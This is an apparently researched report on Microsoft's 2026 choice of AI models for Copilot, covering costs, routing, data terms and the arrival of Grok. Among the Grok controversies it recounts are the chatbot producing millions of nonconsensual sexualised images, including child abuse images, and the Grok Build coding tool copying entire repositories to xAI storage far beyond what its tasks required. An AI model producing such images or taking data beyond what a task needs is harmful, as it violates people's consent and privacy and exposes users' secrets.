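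Microsoft wrote on another page that the setting let the apps "use Anthropic models by default when generating or refining content", which supports IDM's stronger reading. But Berry reported in June that Claude had not replaced GPT as Copilot's default. Both can be right if GPT remained the default in Copilot as a whole while Excel and PowerPoint used Claude by default. That seems the most likely explanation, but Microsoft's wording doesn't confirm it.

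From 4 May, European customers whose administrators had left Claude off since January could find it turned on in Excel, because the new setting was separate from the old one. Copilot could then send the contents of a spreadsheet outside the EU Data Boundary for processing. Microsoft said it encrypted the data in transit and did not store it outside the boundary. It also made the change subject to "available capacity from Anthropic", which meant it depended on Anthropic for computing capacity as well as models.

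### OpenAI's return in July

On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The US government had restricted it to a small number of approved partners until clearing it for wide release that week. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6 is now the preferred model in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), also published on 9 July, announced that GPT-5.6 was now the preferred model in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork. Microsoft had built Cowork with Anthropic and launched it with Claude.

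Jared Spataro, who runs marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, had given a reason to expect such changes. "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill," he told Fortune in March, in remarks that IDM quoted. According to Parekh's summary, OpenAI's models had caught up with Anthropic's, and Lamanna had Copilot use OpenAI's models more for agent mode, the setting for longer tasks in Office, because Microsoft could run them for free.

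Microsoft had a reason to pay for Claude while it was clearly better at spreadsheets, but once GPT was close, GPT had the advantage of being free to Microsoft. The July change therefore looks more like a purchasing decision, which Microsoft could reverse if Anthropic moved ahead again, than a reconciliation with OpenAI.

Microsoft ran GPT-5.6 itself on Azure, as it had with earlier GPT models, and also sent requests to OpenAI's computers through OpenAI's API. Microsoft said that using the API gave customers new models more quickly. It warned that availability of the Azure version might vary between Copilot features.

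To use the second route, Microsoft made OpenAI a subprocessor, as it had done with Anthropic six months earlier. The setting was off by default on 9 July and was switched on automatically for eligible customers on 24 July, unless an administrator had selected "No users". Administrators who assumed that GPT always stayed inside Microsoft's cloud had 15 days to notice the change.

The API route also made Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI's day-to-day operations. If a model runs only on OpenAI's machines, Microsoft cannot give customers the assurance it gave in November 2023. The Azure version of GPT-5.6 limited this dependence if it supported the feature a customer was using.

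IDM noted that Microsoft did not say whether it had reversed the May defaults in Excel and PowerPoint, or how the "preferred" label affected the model picker in Copilot Chat. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the announcement also omitted commercial terms and whether GPT-5.6 would immediately replace earlier defaults for every customer. Quartz wrote that Copilot might select GPT-5.6 when it determined that the model suited a task, or users could choose it where a picker was available.

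On that description, "preferred" might mean only that Copilot often picks GPT-5.6, though how often is unclear. Office Watch's *Claude’s Opus 5 model in Microsoft 365 apps* shows that Claude remained available in Excel later that summer, when the model picker listed Auto, two GPT models and three Claude models, including the new Claude Opus 5.

### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft was also developing its own models, which could replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some tasks. In June 2026, at its Build developer conference, it introduced seven models trained by its Microsoft AI division, called MAI models. They included models for images, speech and programming, as well as MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps with hard problems but uses more computing power.

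Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about one trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model uses only about 35 billion of them for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In half of its layers, a small routing component chooses 8 of 512 groups of parameters, called experts, to process each token. Computers still have to store the whole model, but each token takes far less calculation than it would if the model used every parameter.

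Microsoft trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens of text, then on another 3.55 trillion to strengthen its maths, science and programming. It used about 8,000 Nvidia chips in a single cluster. The team avoided distillation, a common shortcut in which a model is trained on a stronger model's answers, arguing that it makes the new model harder to steer and improve. Distillation would also have fit poorly with Microsoft's aim of becoming independent of OpenAI and Anthropic. MAI-Thinking-1 still divides text into tokens with a vocabulary from OpenAI, which Microsoft kept because its internal tools already used it.

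The model did well on standard tests, though Microsoft AI acknowledged in the report that it "does not lead the field". It solved 52.8% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software projects. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, it scored 46.0%, far behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 59.1% and GPT-5.4 at 75.1%. The rivals' makers reported their own models' scores on both tests and may have used different test conditions.

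### The blind comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6

Benchmarks with right answers are a poor measure of whether people like a model's replies, so Microsoft AI commissioned a blind comparison from Surge, which sells human evaluations to AI developers. The test had 1,276 tasks, all in English, and 30% were conversations with more than one turn. Experts wrote some of the prompts. Others came from logs of Microsoft's consumer chatbot, also called Copilot, after Microsoft had removed those with personal information.

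For each task, a rater saw a reply from MAI-Thinking-1 and one from the rival without knowing which was which. The rater judged each reply separately on five qualities: following instructions, factual accuracy (checked with a search engine), conciseness and relevance, completeness, and style and tone. The rater then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale from −1.5 ("much worse") to 1.5 ("much better").

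| MAI-Thinking-1 against | Won | Tied | Lost | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 6% | 45% | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 5% | 52% | −0.07 ± 0.06 |

Raters slightly preferred Microsoft's model to Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-priced model, but slightly preferred Opus, Anthropic's more expensive model, to Microsoft's. The advantage over Sonnet came from conciseness and style. The differences between those two models in following instructions, accuracy and completeness were within the margin of error.

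The lead over Sonnet is small. If each task produced one comparison, MAI-Thinking-1 won about 625 times and lost about 574. Chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in seven if raters had no real preference. The average preference is somewhat stronger evidence because it also reflects how much raters liked each reply, but it is only just larger than its margin of error.

*Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, Microsoft AI's launch post, says users "preferred" its model to Sonnet. On another page, Microsoft said of the same result that users rated the model "at parity" with Sonnet, which is the safer description.

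The test is also a weak guide to office work. Microsoft excluded prompts that needed outside tools or a special set-up, so raters did not see either model edit a workbook or search a mailbox. By August, when Microsoft opened MAI-Thinking-1 for public testing in Foundry, Excel's model picker also included newer Anthropic models than the one tested.

### A smaller model in Excel

On 7 July, two days before GPT-5.6 became the preferred model, Bloomberg reported, based on a leak, that Microsoft had begun moving some work from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own. This was the first good evidence of MAI models replacing outside ones in Copilot. Bloomberg's source attributed the change to Microsoft's growing worry about the cost of the most advanced models, according to *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026).

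His headline greatly overstated the change. It affected "tens of thousands of prompts" in apps such as Excel and Outlook, and Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* gives this as a weekly figure. Copilot handles many millions of prompts a week. If the change affected 50,000 prompts out of 10 million, it would have moved 0.5% of them to MAI models. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic. She gave data residency, the rules on where a customer's data may go, as another reason for some of the changes.

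Office Watch noted that Microsoft declined to comment on the report. But on 23 July the company confirmed part of it. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) announced that a specialised MAI model was already answering requests in Excel and that, based on user feedback, it was "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks".

Microsoft built its Excel model from MAI-Code-1-Flash, a smaller model for programmers, rather than from MAI-Thinking-1. It trained the model further in a simulated version of Excel. In each exercise the model took actions in a spreadsheet, a grading program scored the result, and the training software adjusted the model to make successful actions more likely. A programming model was a sensible starting point because editing a workbook also requires choosing tools, carrying out exact steps and checking the results.

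Microsoft gave no scores to support its claim that the small MAI model equals GPT-5.6 on "the most common tasks", and that wording leaves out unusual tasks, where a small model is most likely to fail. Feedback from live use can also mislead, because if Copilot sends simple requests to the MAI model and difficult ones to GPT-5.6, similar satisfaction does not mean similar ability. Still, Microsoft only needs the small model to do well on the requests that Copilot sends it.

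Microsoft said the model could run on Nvidia's H100 and older A100 chips as well as the latest ones. A company short of new chips can therefore use machines it already owns for routine work and keep the newest for larger models. Microsoft planned to use the same method for Outlook, PowerPoint and Copilot Chat.

### The cost of each request

Copilot customers paid nothing extra for Claude, so Microsoft bore the difference in cost when one model replaced another. Its cost depended on which company owned the model and which ran it.

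| Model | Who ran it for Copilot | What Microsoft paid for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT on Azure | Microsoft | Computing, with no licence fee |
| GPT through OpenAI's API | OpenAI | Terms undisclosed |
| Claude | Anthropic, on other companies' clouds | Anthropic's fees |
| MAI | Microsoft | Computing and the cost of training the model |

Lamanna's teams built a model router, a program that chooses a model for each request. According to Parekh's summary, it uses one of Microsoft's own language models to pick the cheapest model that can do the job without losing quality. Most Office users now let the router choose for them through Auto.

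Microsoft hasn't published its costs per request, so these figures are invented. Suppose Copilot receives a million requests in a week. A large model costs 2 cents a request and a small one 0.2 cents, and 70% of the requests are easy enough for the small one. Sending every request to the large model would cost $20,000.

With a router, the 300,000 hard requests cost $6,000 on the large model and the 700,000 easy ones cost $1,400 on the small one. The router reads every request, which adds $500 at 0.05 cents each. If the small model fails on 5% of its requests and the large model repeats them, that adds another $700. The total is then $8,600, a saving of 57%.

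More generally, if *e* is the share of easy requests, *L* and *S* are the costs of the large and small models, *r* is the router's cost per request and *f* is the small model's failure rate, then the average saving per request is:

*e*(*L* − *S*) − *r* − *efL*

With the numbers above, the saving is 1.14 cents per request, and it would not disappear until the small model failed on about 86% of the requests it received. Customers would abandon Copilot long before that, so the practical limit on routing is the number of bad answers users will accept, which the formula omits. The formula also includes only failures that someone notices. If a small model puts a wrong total in a budget and nobody checks it, Microsoft's bill doesn't rise.

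At the same invented prices, moving 50,000 requests a week from the large model to the small one would save $900, so the changes Bloomberg reported probably saved very little at first. By October 2026 Microsoft was on course to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for Copilot, according to Parekh, or about $38 million a week. The July changes make more sense as a trial of something Microsoft hoped to do on a much larger scale.

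Claude offers the largest potential savings because Microsoft pays for every use. If the router can move a tenth of Claude's paid work to GPT on Azure or to an MAI model, Microsoft avoids about $200 million a year in fees, minus the cost of running the replacement. Moving work from GPT on Azure to an MAI model saves only the difference in computing costs. On cost alone, Microsoft has at least as much reason to replace Claude with its own models in Copilot as it has to replace GPT.

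The Excel model picker that Office Watch showed in late summer listed none of Microsoft's own MAI models, although one was already answering requests in the app. Users could avoid it by choosing GPT or Claude, but apparently they could get it only by leaving the picker on Auto.

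## Grok in other Microsoft products, and its record, May 2025 to August 2026

Excel's model picker did not list Grok in late summer 2026 either, but Microsoft had been selling xAI's models elsewhere for more than a year. It made them available to developers in Foundry in May 2025, then added them to GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio. Meanwhile, Grok caused several scandals that would deter a cautious buyer, and its owner was suing Microsoft.

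| Model and product | Available from | Who could use it | Whose terms covered the data | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 in Foundry | May 2025 | Azure developers | Probably Microsoft's, as host and seller | Optional content filter |
| Grok 4 in Foundry | September 2025 | Azure developers | Probably Microsoft's | Safety tests; content filter on by default |
| Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio | February 2026 | US organisations whose administrator agreed | xAI's | Safety tests; off by default |
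| Grok 4.1 Fast in Foundry | February 2026 | Azure developers | Probably Microsoft's | Safety instructions that customers could not remove |
| Grok 4.6 in GitHub Copilot | August 2026 | Subscribers to five GitHub Copilot plans | Not stated in GitHub's announcement | Off by default for organisations |

### Grok 3 and Grok 4 in Foundry

Nadella announced Grok 3 in his opening speech at Microsoft's Build conference in May 2025. GeekWire reported that Microsoft would host the model and bill customers directly, so developers could apparently use Grok without dealing with xAI. After a free preview of about two weeks, Microsoft charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

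Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) presented Grok as evidence of an open approach, "rather than relying on a single model provider". Four months later, Microsoft put Claude in Copilot. But adding one model to a catalogue of hundreds committed Microsoft to very little, and Foundry's customers were developers who could test a model for themselves. Microsoft let them decide whether, and how strictly, to filter Grok's replies for hate, violence and sexual content.

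Microsoft was much more careful with the next version, Grok 4. In early July 2025, days before xAI released it, the Grok chatbot published a series of pro-Hitler posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update, not the underlying language model. It said the update had run for 16 hours and led the chatbot to echo extremist posts by X users.

The posts caused considerable concern at Microsoft, which was preparing to offer Grok 4 in Foundry, according to Dataconomy. Microsoft usually released new OpenAI models on Azure as soon as they came out, but it spent July red-teaming Grok 4 (deliberately trying to provoke harmful or insecure behaviour) and announced nothing.

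Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* describes a private preview before the general launch. Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers on 29 September, nearly three months after xAI released it. Microsoft said it had spent the previous month working with xAI on the model's safety, and it now turned the content filter on by default. Ten days before the launch, the European Commission had sent X questions about Grok's antisemitic posts, according to a Commission statement carried by IT-Online.

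A filter like this checks a reply after the model has written it. It can stop an obvious slur from reaching the customer, but it will probably miss a slanted summary of the news. If xAI's explanation was right, Foundry customers were at less risk than X users, because the fault was in the chatbot on X and not in the model Microsoft hosted.

### The sexualised images and the European investigations

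In December 2025, X users discovered they could tag Grok's account and have it undress people in photographs. Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to figures from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. It produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

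The company first limited the image tool to paying subscribers. It then announced that it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, as PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* reports. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, welcomed the measures on 15 January but kept its investigation open.

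The measures did not solve the problem. In June, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. People were also openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. A business that wants Grok only to write text may have more reason to worry about this staffing than about the images, because it would rely on xAI to find and fix other faults. xAI may have hired more safety staff since, but the problems Wired found in June are not encouraging.

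Five European authorities opened investigations or widened existing ones. The table below draws on Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and announcements by the British and Irish privacy regulators, the ICO (2026) and the Data Protection Commission (2026). The French details come from Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) and from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

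| Authority | Started | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January 2026 | Whether X protected British users from illegal content | Open, with no provisional finding |
| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Undecided |
| ICO | 3 February 2026 | How X and xAI handled personal data in connection with Grok | No published outcome |
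| Data Protection Commission | 16 February 2026 | Whether X broke European privacy law over the images | No published outcome |
| Paris prosecutor | 2025, widened to the images in January 2026 | Several suspected offences by X, including some involving Grok | With investigating judges since May |

The Commission's case is about what X did before the scandal. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify serious risks from their services and reduce them. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three published annual risk reports and had rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 on other grounds: deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data.

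On 14 October, Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of its case against X for the time being. It had found that some users could see pornography on X without proving their age, but X fixed that fault, which had little to do with Grok. Ofcom is still investigating whether X protected people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

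French prosecutors have gone furthest. They first examined X's algorithms, then added Grok's Holocaust denial in November 2025 and the sexual deepfakes in January 2026. They raided X's French offices in February, and Musk did not appear when they summoned him for questioning in April. In May the prosecutor asked judges to place Musk, X and xAI under formal investigation, which comes well before any trial. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child abuse images and in denying crimes against humanity, according to Newsday. X denies the allegations and has called the investigation "politically motivated".

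Most of these cases concern the social network, and only the ICO and the Paris prosecutor are pursuing xAI itself. Using Grok through Microsoft to summarise contracts is very different from the conduct under investigation. The main risk for a company that does so is probably that a fine or a court order changes what xAI can offer. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI. Clubic reported that SpaceX estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in documents for its stock market listing.

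The Irish regulator has also questioned how X obtains training data, an issue closer to office customers' concerns. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. In November 2026 it asked X to stop training models on information about other people gathered by the Grok Bot agent. X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Office emails contain much information about other people, so an employer would want a clear promise about training before letting Grok read them.

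### Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio

Microsoft added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio on 19 February 2026. In *More choice, more flexibility*, it promised that xAI would not retain customers' data or use it to train its models. Microsoft also said that the model could not generate images, which ruled out the misuse that had just caused the scandal on X.

Suppose an insurer wants an agent that answers employees' questions about its claims rules. An administrator first has to allow external models for the whole organisation. The employee building the agent, whom Microsoft calls a maker, then selects Grok as the agent's main model. While Grok was still in preview, the maker also had to work in an early-access environment.

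When a colleague asks whether a policy covers flood damage, Copilot Studio sends the question to xAI's servers along with the material the agent needs. Grok chooses which of the agent's tools to use and writes the answer. If the administrator does nothing, the insurer's existing agents keep working as before, without Grok.

The insurer's data leaves Microsoft's "compliance and audit boundaries", according to Microsoft's notice to administrators, *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio for US customers* (2026). xAI's terms replace Microsoft's product terms, data-protection addendum and commitments on data location. Microsoft also described the customer's relationship with xAI as independent of Microsoft. If xAI broke the promise about retention and training, the insurer would presumably have to take that up with xAI.

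Grok therefore entered Copilot Studio on much the same terms that Claude had left behind six weeks earlier, when Anthropic became a subprocessor.

Microsoft let only makers in the United States use Grok and said it was still evaluating other regions. It gave no reason for the limit. The investigations in Europe may have influenced the decision, as may the concerns about data location that had led Microsoft to leave Claude off there.

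Eight days later, Microsoft released the same model in Foundry. *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026) reported that Microsoft's tests had found signs of greater risk in Grok 4.1 Fast than in other models on Azure, and warned that customers might see more explicit or harmful content. Microsoft therefore added a safety prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every request, which customers could not switch off. It advised developers to add their own safety instructions, filter the model's output and run their own tests before using it in a finished product.

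Microsoft had not mentioned these test results in either Copilot Studio announcement, saying only that every model there first went through security, safety and quality evaluations. The compulsory safety prompt was part of Microsoft's own deployment of Grok, but xAI ran the version in Copilot Studio, so makers may have had less protection than developers. They probably needed more, since Microsoft designed Copilot Studio for people who may not be programmers.

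### Grok Build and GitHub Copilot

Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub made Grok Code Fast 1 generally available to programmers in October 2025. An organisation's employees could use it only after an administrator enabled it (GitHub, 2025). GitHub was about to add a much stronger model in July 2026 when xAI's own programming tool caused a new scandal.

The tool, Grok Build, answers questions about a programmer's code and edits it. In mid-July a security researcher found that it was copying entire repositories, which hold all the files of a software project, to xAI-controlled storage on Google's cloud. In one test Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*.

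Repositories often contain passwords and API keys, which let software log in to other services. Anyone who obtains a key can use it until its owner replaces it, so deleting the uploaded files doesn't remove the danger.

The uploads seemed to stop soon after the researcher published the finding, without users installing an update. xAI said it never kept code from customers whose contracts ruled out retention, and Musk promised to delete all the user data it had uploaded before then. Axios noted that it was still unclear how many people the problem had affected, how long xAI had stored their code, whether anyone had looked at it, and how customers could check that it was gone.

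Axios also mentioned Anthropic, which keeps data from users of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days for its safety work. But Copilot customers had to accept that rule before using the model, while many Grok Build users apparently did not know that the tool was uploading their whole repositories.

Two weeks later GitHub added Grok 4.5 to GitHub Copilot. This was less reckless than the timing suggests, because the fault was in Grok Build, the software around the model, and GitHub Copilot uses its own software to select the code a model receives. A company could reasonably distrust Grok Build and still use Grok through GitHub. But it would need to know what happened to the code GitHub sent, and GitHub (2026) did not say in its announcement who ran the model or whose data terms applied.

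On 14 August, 17 days later, Grok 4.6 succeeded Grok 4.5 as xAI's latest model in GitHub Copilot. GitHub (2026) offered it on its Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. On Business and Enterprise, the plans for organisations, the model was off until an administrator enabled it. The announcement also included no information about hosting or data terms.

### Ability and price

The best available guide to what the two models added is GitHub's own testing, in which GitHub reported strong results on programming tasks done by typing commands. Grok 4.5 was especially good at using several tools at once and acting quickly. It could also take in up to 500,000 tokens, roughly the length of several novels. Grok 4.6 did best on longer jobs that required sustained reasoning. But GitHub published no scores and did not say how either model compared with GPT or Claude.

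There is even less evidence about office work. xAI called Grok 4.6 its "latest coding model", though Google Cloud's catalogue entry, *Grok 4.6*, also lists "knowledge work" among the tasks the model was built for. Programming ability can carry over to spreadsheets, as it did with Microsoft's own Excel model, but showing that Grok could match GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 in Office would still have required tests on real workbooks and slides.

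xAI's *Grok 4.5 in GitHub Copilot* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 in GitHub Copilot* (2026) give the same rates for both models, and GitHub charged its customers the supplier's list price. The last column of the table below shows the cost of one request with 20,000 tokens of input (about 15,000 English words) and a 1,000-token reply.

| Model | Seller | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example request |
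|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Microsoft | $3.00 | $15.00 | 7.5 cents |
| Grok 4 | Microsoft | $5.50 | $27.50 | 13.8 cents |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Microsoft | $0.20 | $0.50 | 0.45 cents |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | xAI | $2.00 | $6.00 | 4.6 cents |

At these rates, Grok 4.6 cost about a third as much as Grok 4 for the same request but ten times as much as the small, fast model in Copilot Studio.

A model with a lower list price can cost more to use if it produces more tokens. Suppliers generally charge for a reasoning model's intermediate steps as output. If a model priced at $6 per million output tokens produces 5,000 of them, the output costs 3 cents. If a model priced at $15 per million produces 1,500 for the same task, the output costs 2.25 cents.

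Grok could hardly match GPT on price for Microsoft, which pays no licence fee for GPT on Azure, but it might have cost less than Claude. Whether it did depends on the discounts Microsoft negotiated with each supplier and on how often users had to ask again after a poor answer.

Any advantage could also disappear quickly. By September, GitHub (2026) had added two newer competitors to GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

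### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft

Musk added Microsoft to his lawsuit against OpenAI in 2024, alleging that the two companies had formed an AI monopoly. Microsoft was already a defendant when Nadella announced Grok 3 at Build. By the time the case went to trial in April 2026, Microsoft had also put Grok in GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio.

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding OpenAI. He also wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct the damages to a charitable trust. Fortune (2026) put the damages at $150 billion, while other reports put them at $134 billion. Undoing the structure would have threatened Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI. It could also have made other suppliers, including Musk's company, more valuable to Microsoft.

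Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft on 18 May 2026, a day short of a year after Microsoft began offering Grok. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They did not consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld it (The Decoder, 2026), and the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

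Microsoft welcomed the decision and said it remained committed to working with OpenAI. Musk complained that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality". He said he would take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. A successful appeal could revive the claim against Microsoft. Even so, Microsoft's GitHub added Grok 4.5 ten weeks after the verdict.

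## What Microsoft released in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Microsoft announced in "Expanding model choice in Copilot with Grok" that it was adding Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Quintet (2026) reported the news that day in *Microsoft Adds Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint*. Some of the most detailed accounts came out on Monday 14 September.

The release was a preview, and few people could use it. Kurt Shintaku, a Microsoft employee who works with state and local governments in California, listed the conditions in *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint* (2026). Users needed a Copilot licence, and either they or their employer had to belong to the Frontier program. Grok was also off until an administrator enabled it. It worked only in Word, Excel and PowerPoint because Microsoft wanted to evaluate possible uses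 before adding it to Copilot Chat.

Customers in the European Union, the EFTA countries and the United Kingdom could not use Grok during the preview. Elsewhere, Microsoft released it in phases, so some eligible customers had to wait, according to *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026).

Microsoft hasn't said how many people could use the preview. At most about 20 million people were paying for Copilot features in May, and the preview was open only to those in the Frontier program, outside Europe, whose administrators had agreed. The number who could use it was probably a small fraction of 20 million.

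Reports of the announcement mention only "Grok models", with no version number. Microsoft usually names the version when it adds a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Earlier that month, for example, it announced GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in Copilot.

Grok 4.6 is the most likely version, since it was xAI's latest model and GitHub Copilot had offered it for a month. But Microsoft had chosen the much smaller and cheaper Grok 4.1 Fast for Copilot Studio. Administrators who didn't know the version couldn't tell which published test results applied.

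xAI also has its own Office product, which is easy to confuse with this one. Newsquawk's *SpaceXAI (SPCX) announces it is bringing Grok into Microsoft Excel* describes Grok for Excel as a free add-in. An employee who installs it is using xAI's software, presumably under xAI's terms. Turning Grok off in Copilot may therefore not keep it out of a company's spreadsheets, and an administrator who wants to do that should check the settings for add-ins too.

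### Whose contract covered the data

When Microsoft put Grok in Copilot Studio in February, xAI ran the model outside Microsoft's systems and under its own terms. According to Microsoft's instructions for Copilot Studio, makers had to review and accept those terms before using the model. xAI's *SpaceXSI Data Processing Addendum* (2026), which uses another name for the company, is an example of such terms and forms part of an agreement directly between xAI and its business customer.

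Microsoft made xAI a subprocessor for the Office apps. Shintaku said that Microsoft's Product Terms and data-protection addendum therefore applied to Grok there, as they did to Claude. Customers didn't need a separate contract with xAI.

xAI, an outside company, still almost certainly receives the text of each of their requests, along with whatever material Copilot adds. Microsoft made xAI a subprocessor, which it would have had little reason to do if it ran Grok on its own computers for Copilot, as it does for Foundry.

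Microsoft's rules for subprocessors limit what xAI may do with that text. In the February 2025 edition of its subprocessor list, which predates xAI's inclusion, Microsoft (2025) allowed subprocessors to process customer data only for the work it had hired them to do. Training the next version of Grok on the text of a customer's budget would presumably break that rule.

Microsoft had already promised in February that xAI would not retain Copilot Studio customers' data or train models on it. The main change in September was which company was responsible to the customer if something went wrong. A Copilot Studio customer would have had to pursue xAI under xAI's contract, while a customer using Grok in Excel could enforce the terms it had already signed with Microsoft.

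When Anthropic became a subprocessor, Microsoft extended its copyright commitment to Claude in Copilot. Shintaku did not mention that commitment in his summary of Grok's terms. It probably applies to Grok too, because it covers Copilot as a product, but a company that plans to publish text written by Grok should ask Microsoft. The subprocessor list also gives processing locations, so customers can check which countries their data may go to.

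Shintaku's post ends with a short list of the ways Copilot gets its models. The first entry, "Open AI-hosted", seems to be a slip for GPT models that Microsoft itself runs on Azure. *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile* (Berry, 2026) reports that Azure hosting was still Copilot's default route to GPT in late August. The table below corrects that entry and adds the settings that applied when Grok arrived.

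| Model | Who ran it for Copilot | Legal arrangement | Setting in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's own service | The switch for OpenAI as a subprocessor did not affect it |
| GPT through OpenAI | OpenAI | Subprocessor | On for eligible customers unless an administrator opted out |
| Claude | Anthropic, on other companies' clouds | Subprocessor | On for most customers outside Europe; separate settings in Europe |
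| Grok | Almost certainly xAI | Subprocessor | Off; unavailable in the EU, EFTA countries and UK |

Administrators could easily confuse the old arrangement with the new one. Shintaku warned readers about a Microsoft help page called "Connect to SpaceXAI models", which was still online and described the old Copilot Studio arrangement. He summed it up as "use at your own risk".

The settings for the two arrangements can look similar, as Anthropic's move from one to the other shows. Under the old arrangement, according to Microsoft's instructions, an administrator accepted Anthropic's terms under "AI providers for other large language models". The new switch was on the same settings page, under "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors", but it put customers' data under Microsoft's contract instead of Anthropic's.

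### A request from Chicago

Suppose an analyst at a furniture chain in Chicago has a workbook with two years of sales from 60 shops. She wants to try using Grok to find out why profit margins fell in the spring. Her employer pays for Copilot and belongs to the Frontier program.

First, the chain's administrator has to enable xAI in the Microsoft 365 admin center. If this works like the switch for Anthropic, only someone with the global administrator role, the most powerful one, can do it. In the spring, Microsoft announced a control for limiting an outside supplier, such as Anthropic or xAI, to particular users or groups. Microsoft wrote that announcement with the older xAI arrangement in mind, but if the control also works for the new one, the chain could let only the finance team test Grok.

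The analyst opens Copilot in Excel, picks Grok from the menu and types her question. Copilot selects the relevant parts of the workbook. If she asked it to consider what suppliers said about prices, it may also search her email. Copilot then sends this material to xAI, along with her question and Microsoft's standing instructions.

Grok might reply that timber costs rose in March while 12 shops were offering unusually large discounts. It could also return instructions for adding a chart and a column of margins by shop. Copilot runs its checks on the reply, and Excel makes the changes. A longer task may need several such exchanges.

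Using Grok through Copilot limits the risk of uploading more data than a task needs. In July, xAI's programming tool Grok Build uploaded whole software projects when it needed only a few files. In Excel, Microsoft's software rather than xAI's selects what to send. But the analyst's workbook may contain confidential figures, and Copilot may have to send many of them to answer her question.

Her colleague in Frankfurt works for the chain's German subsidiary, which has its own Microsoft account. He has a Copilot licence and access to Frontier, but he can't choose Grok and his administrator can't enable it. Quickenden quoted Microsoft's rule that Grok "will not be available to Frontier customers" in the EU, the EFTA countries or the UK during the preview. The Italian news site Punto Informatico mentioned the exclusion in its headline, *Grok arriva in Word, Excel e PowerPoint, ma l'Europa resta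 fuori* ("Grok comes to Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but Europe is left out").

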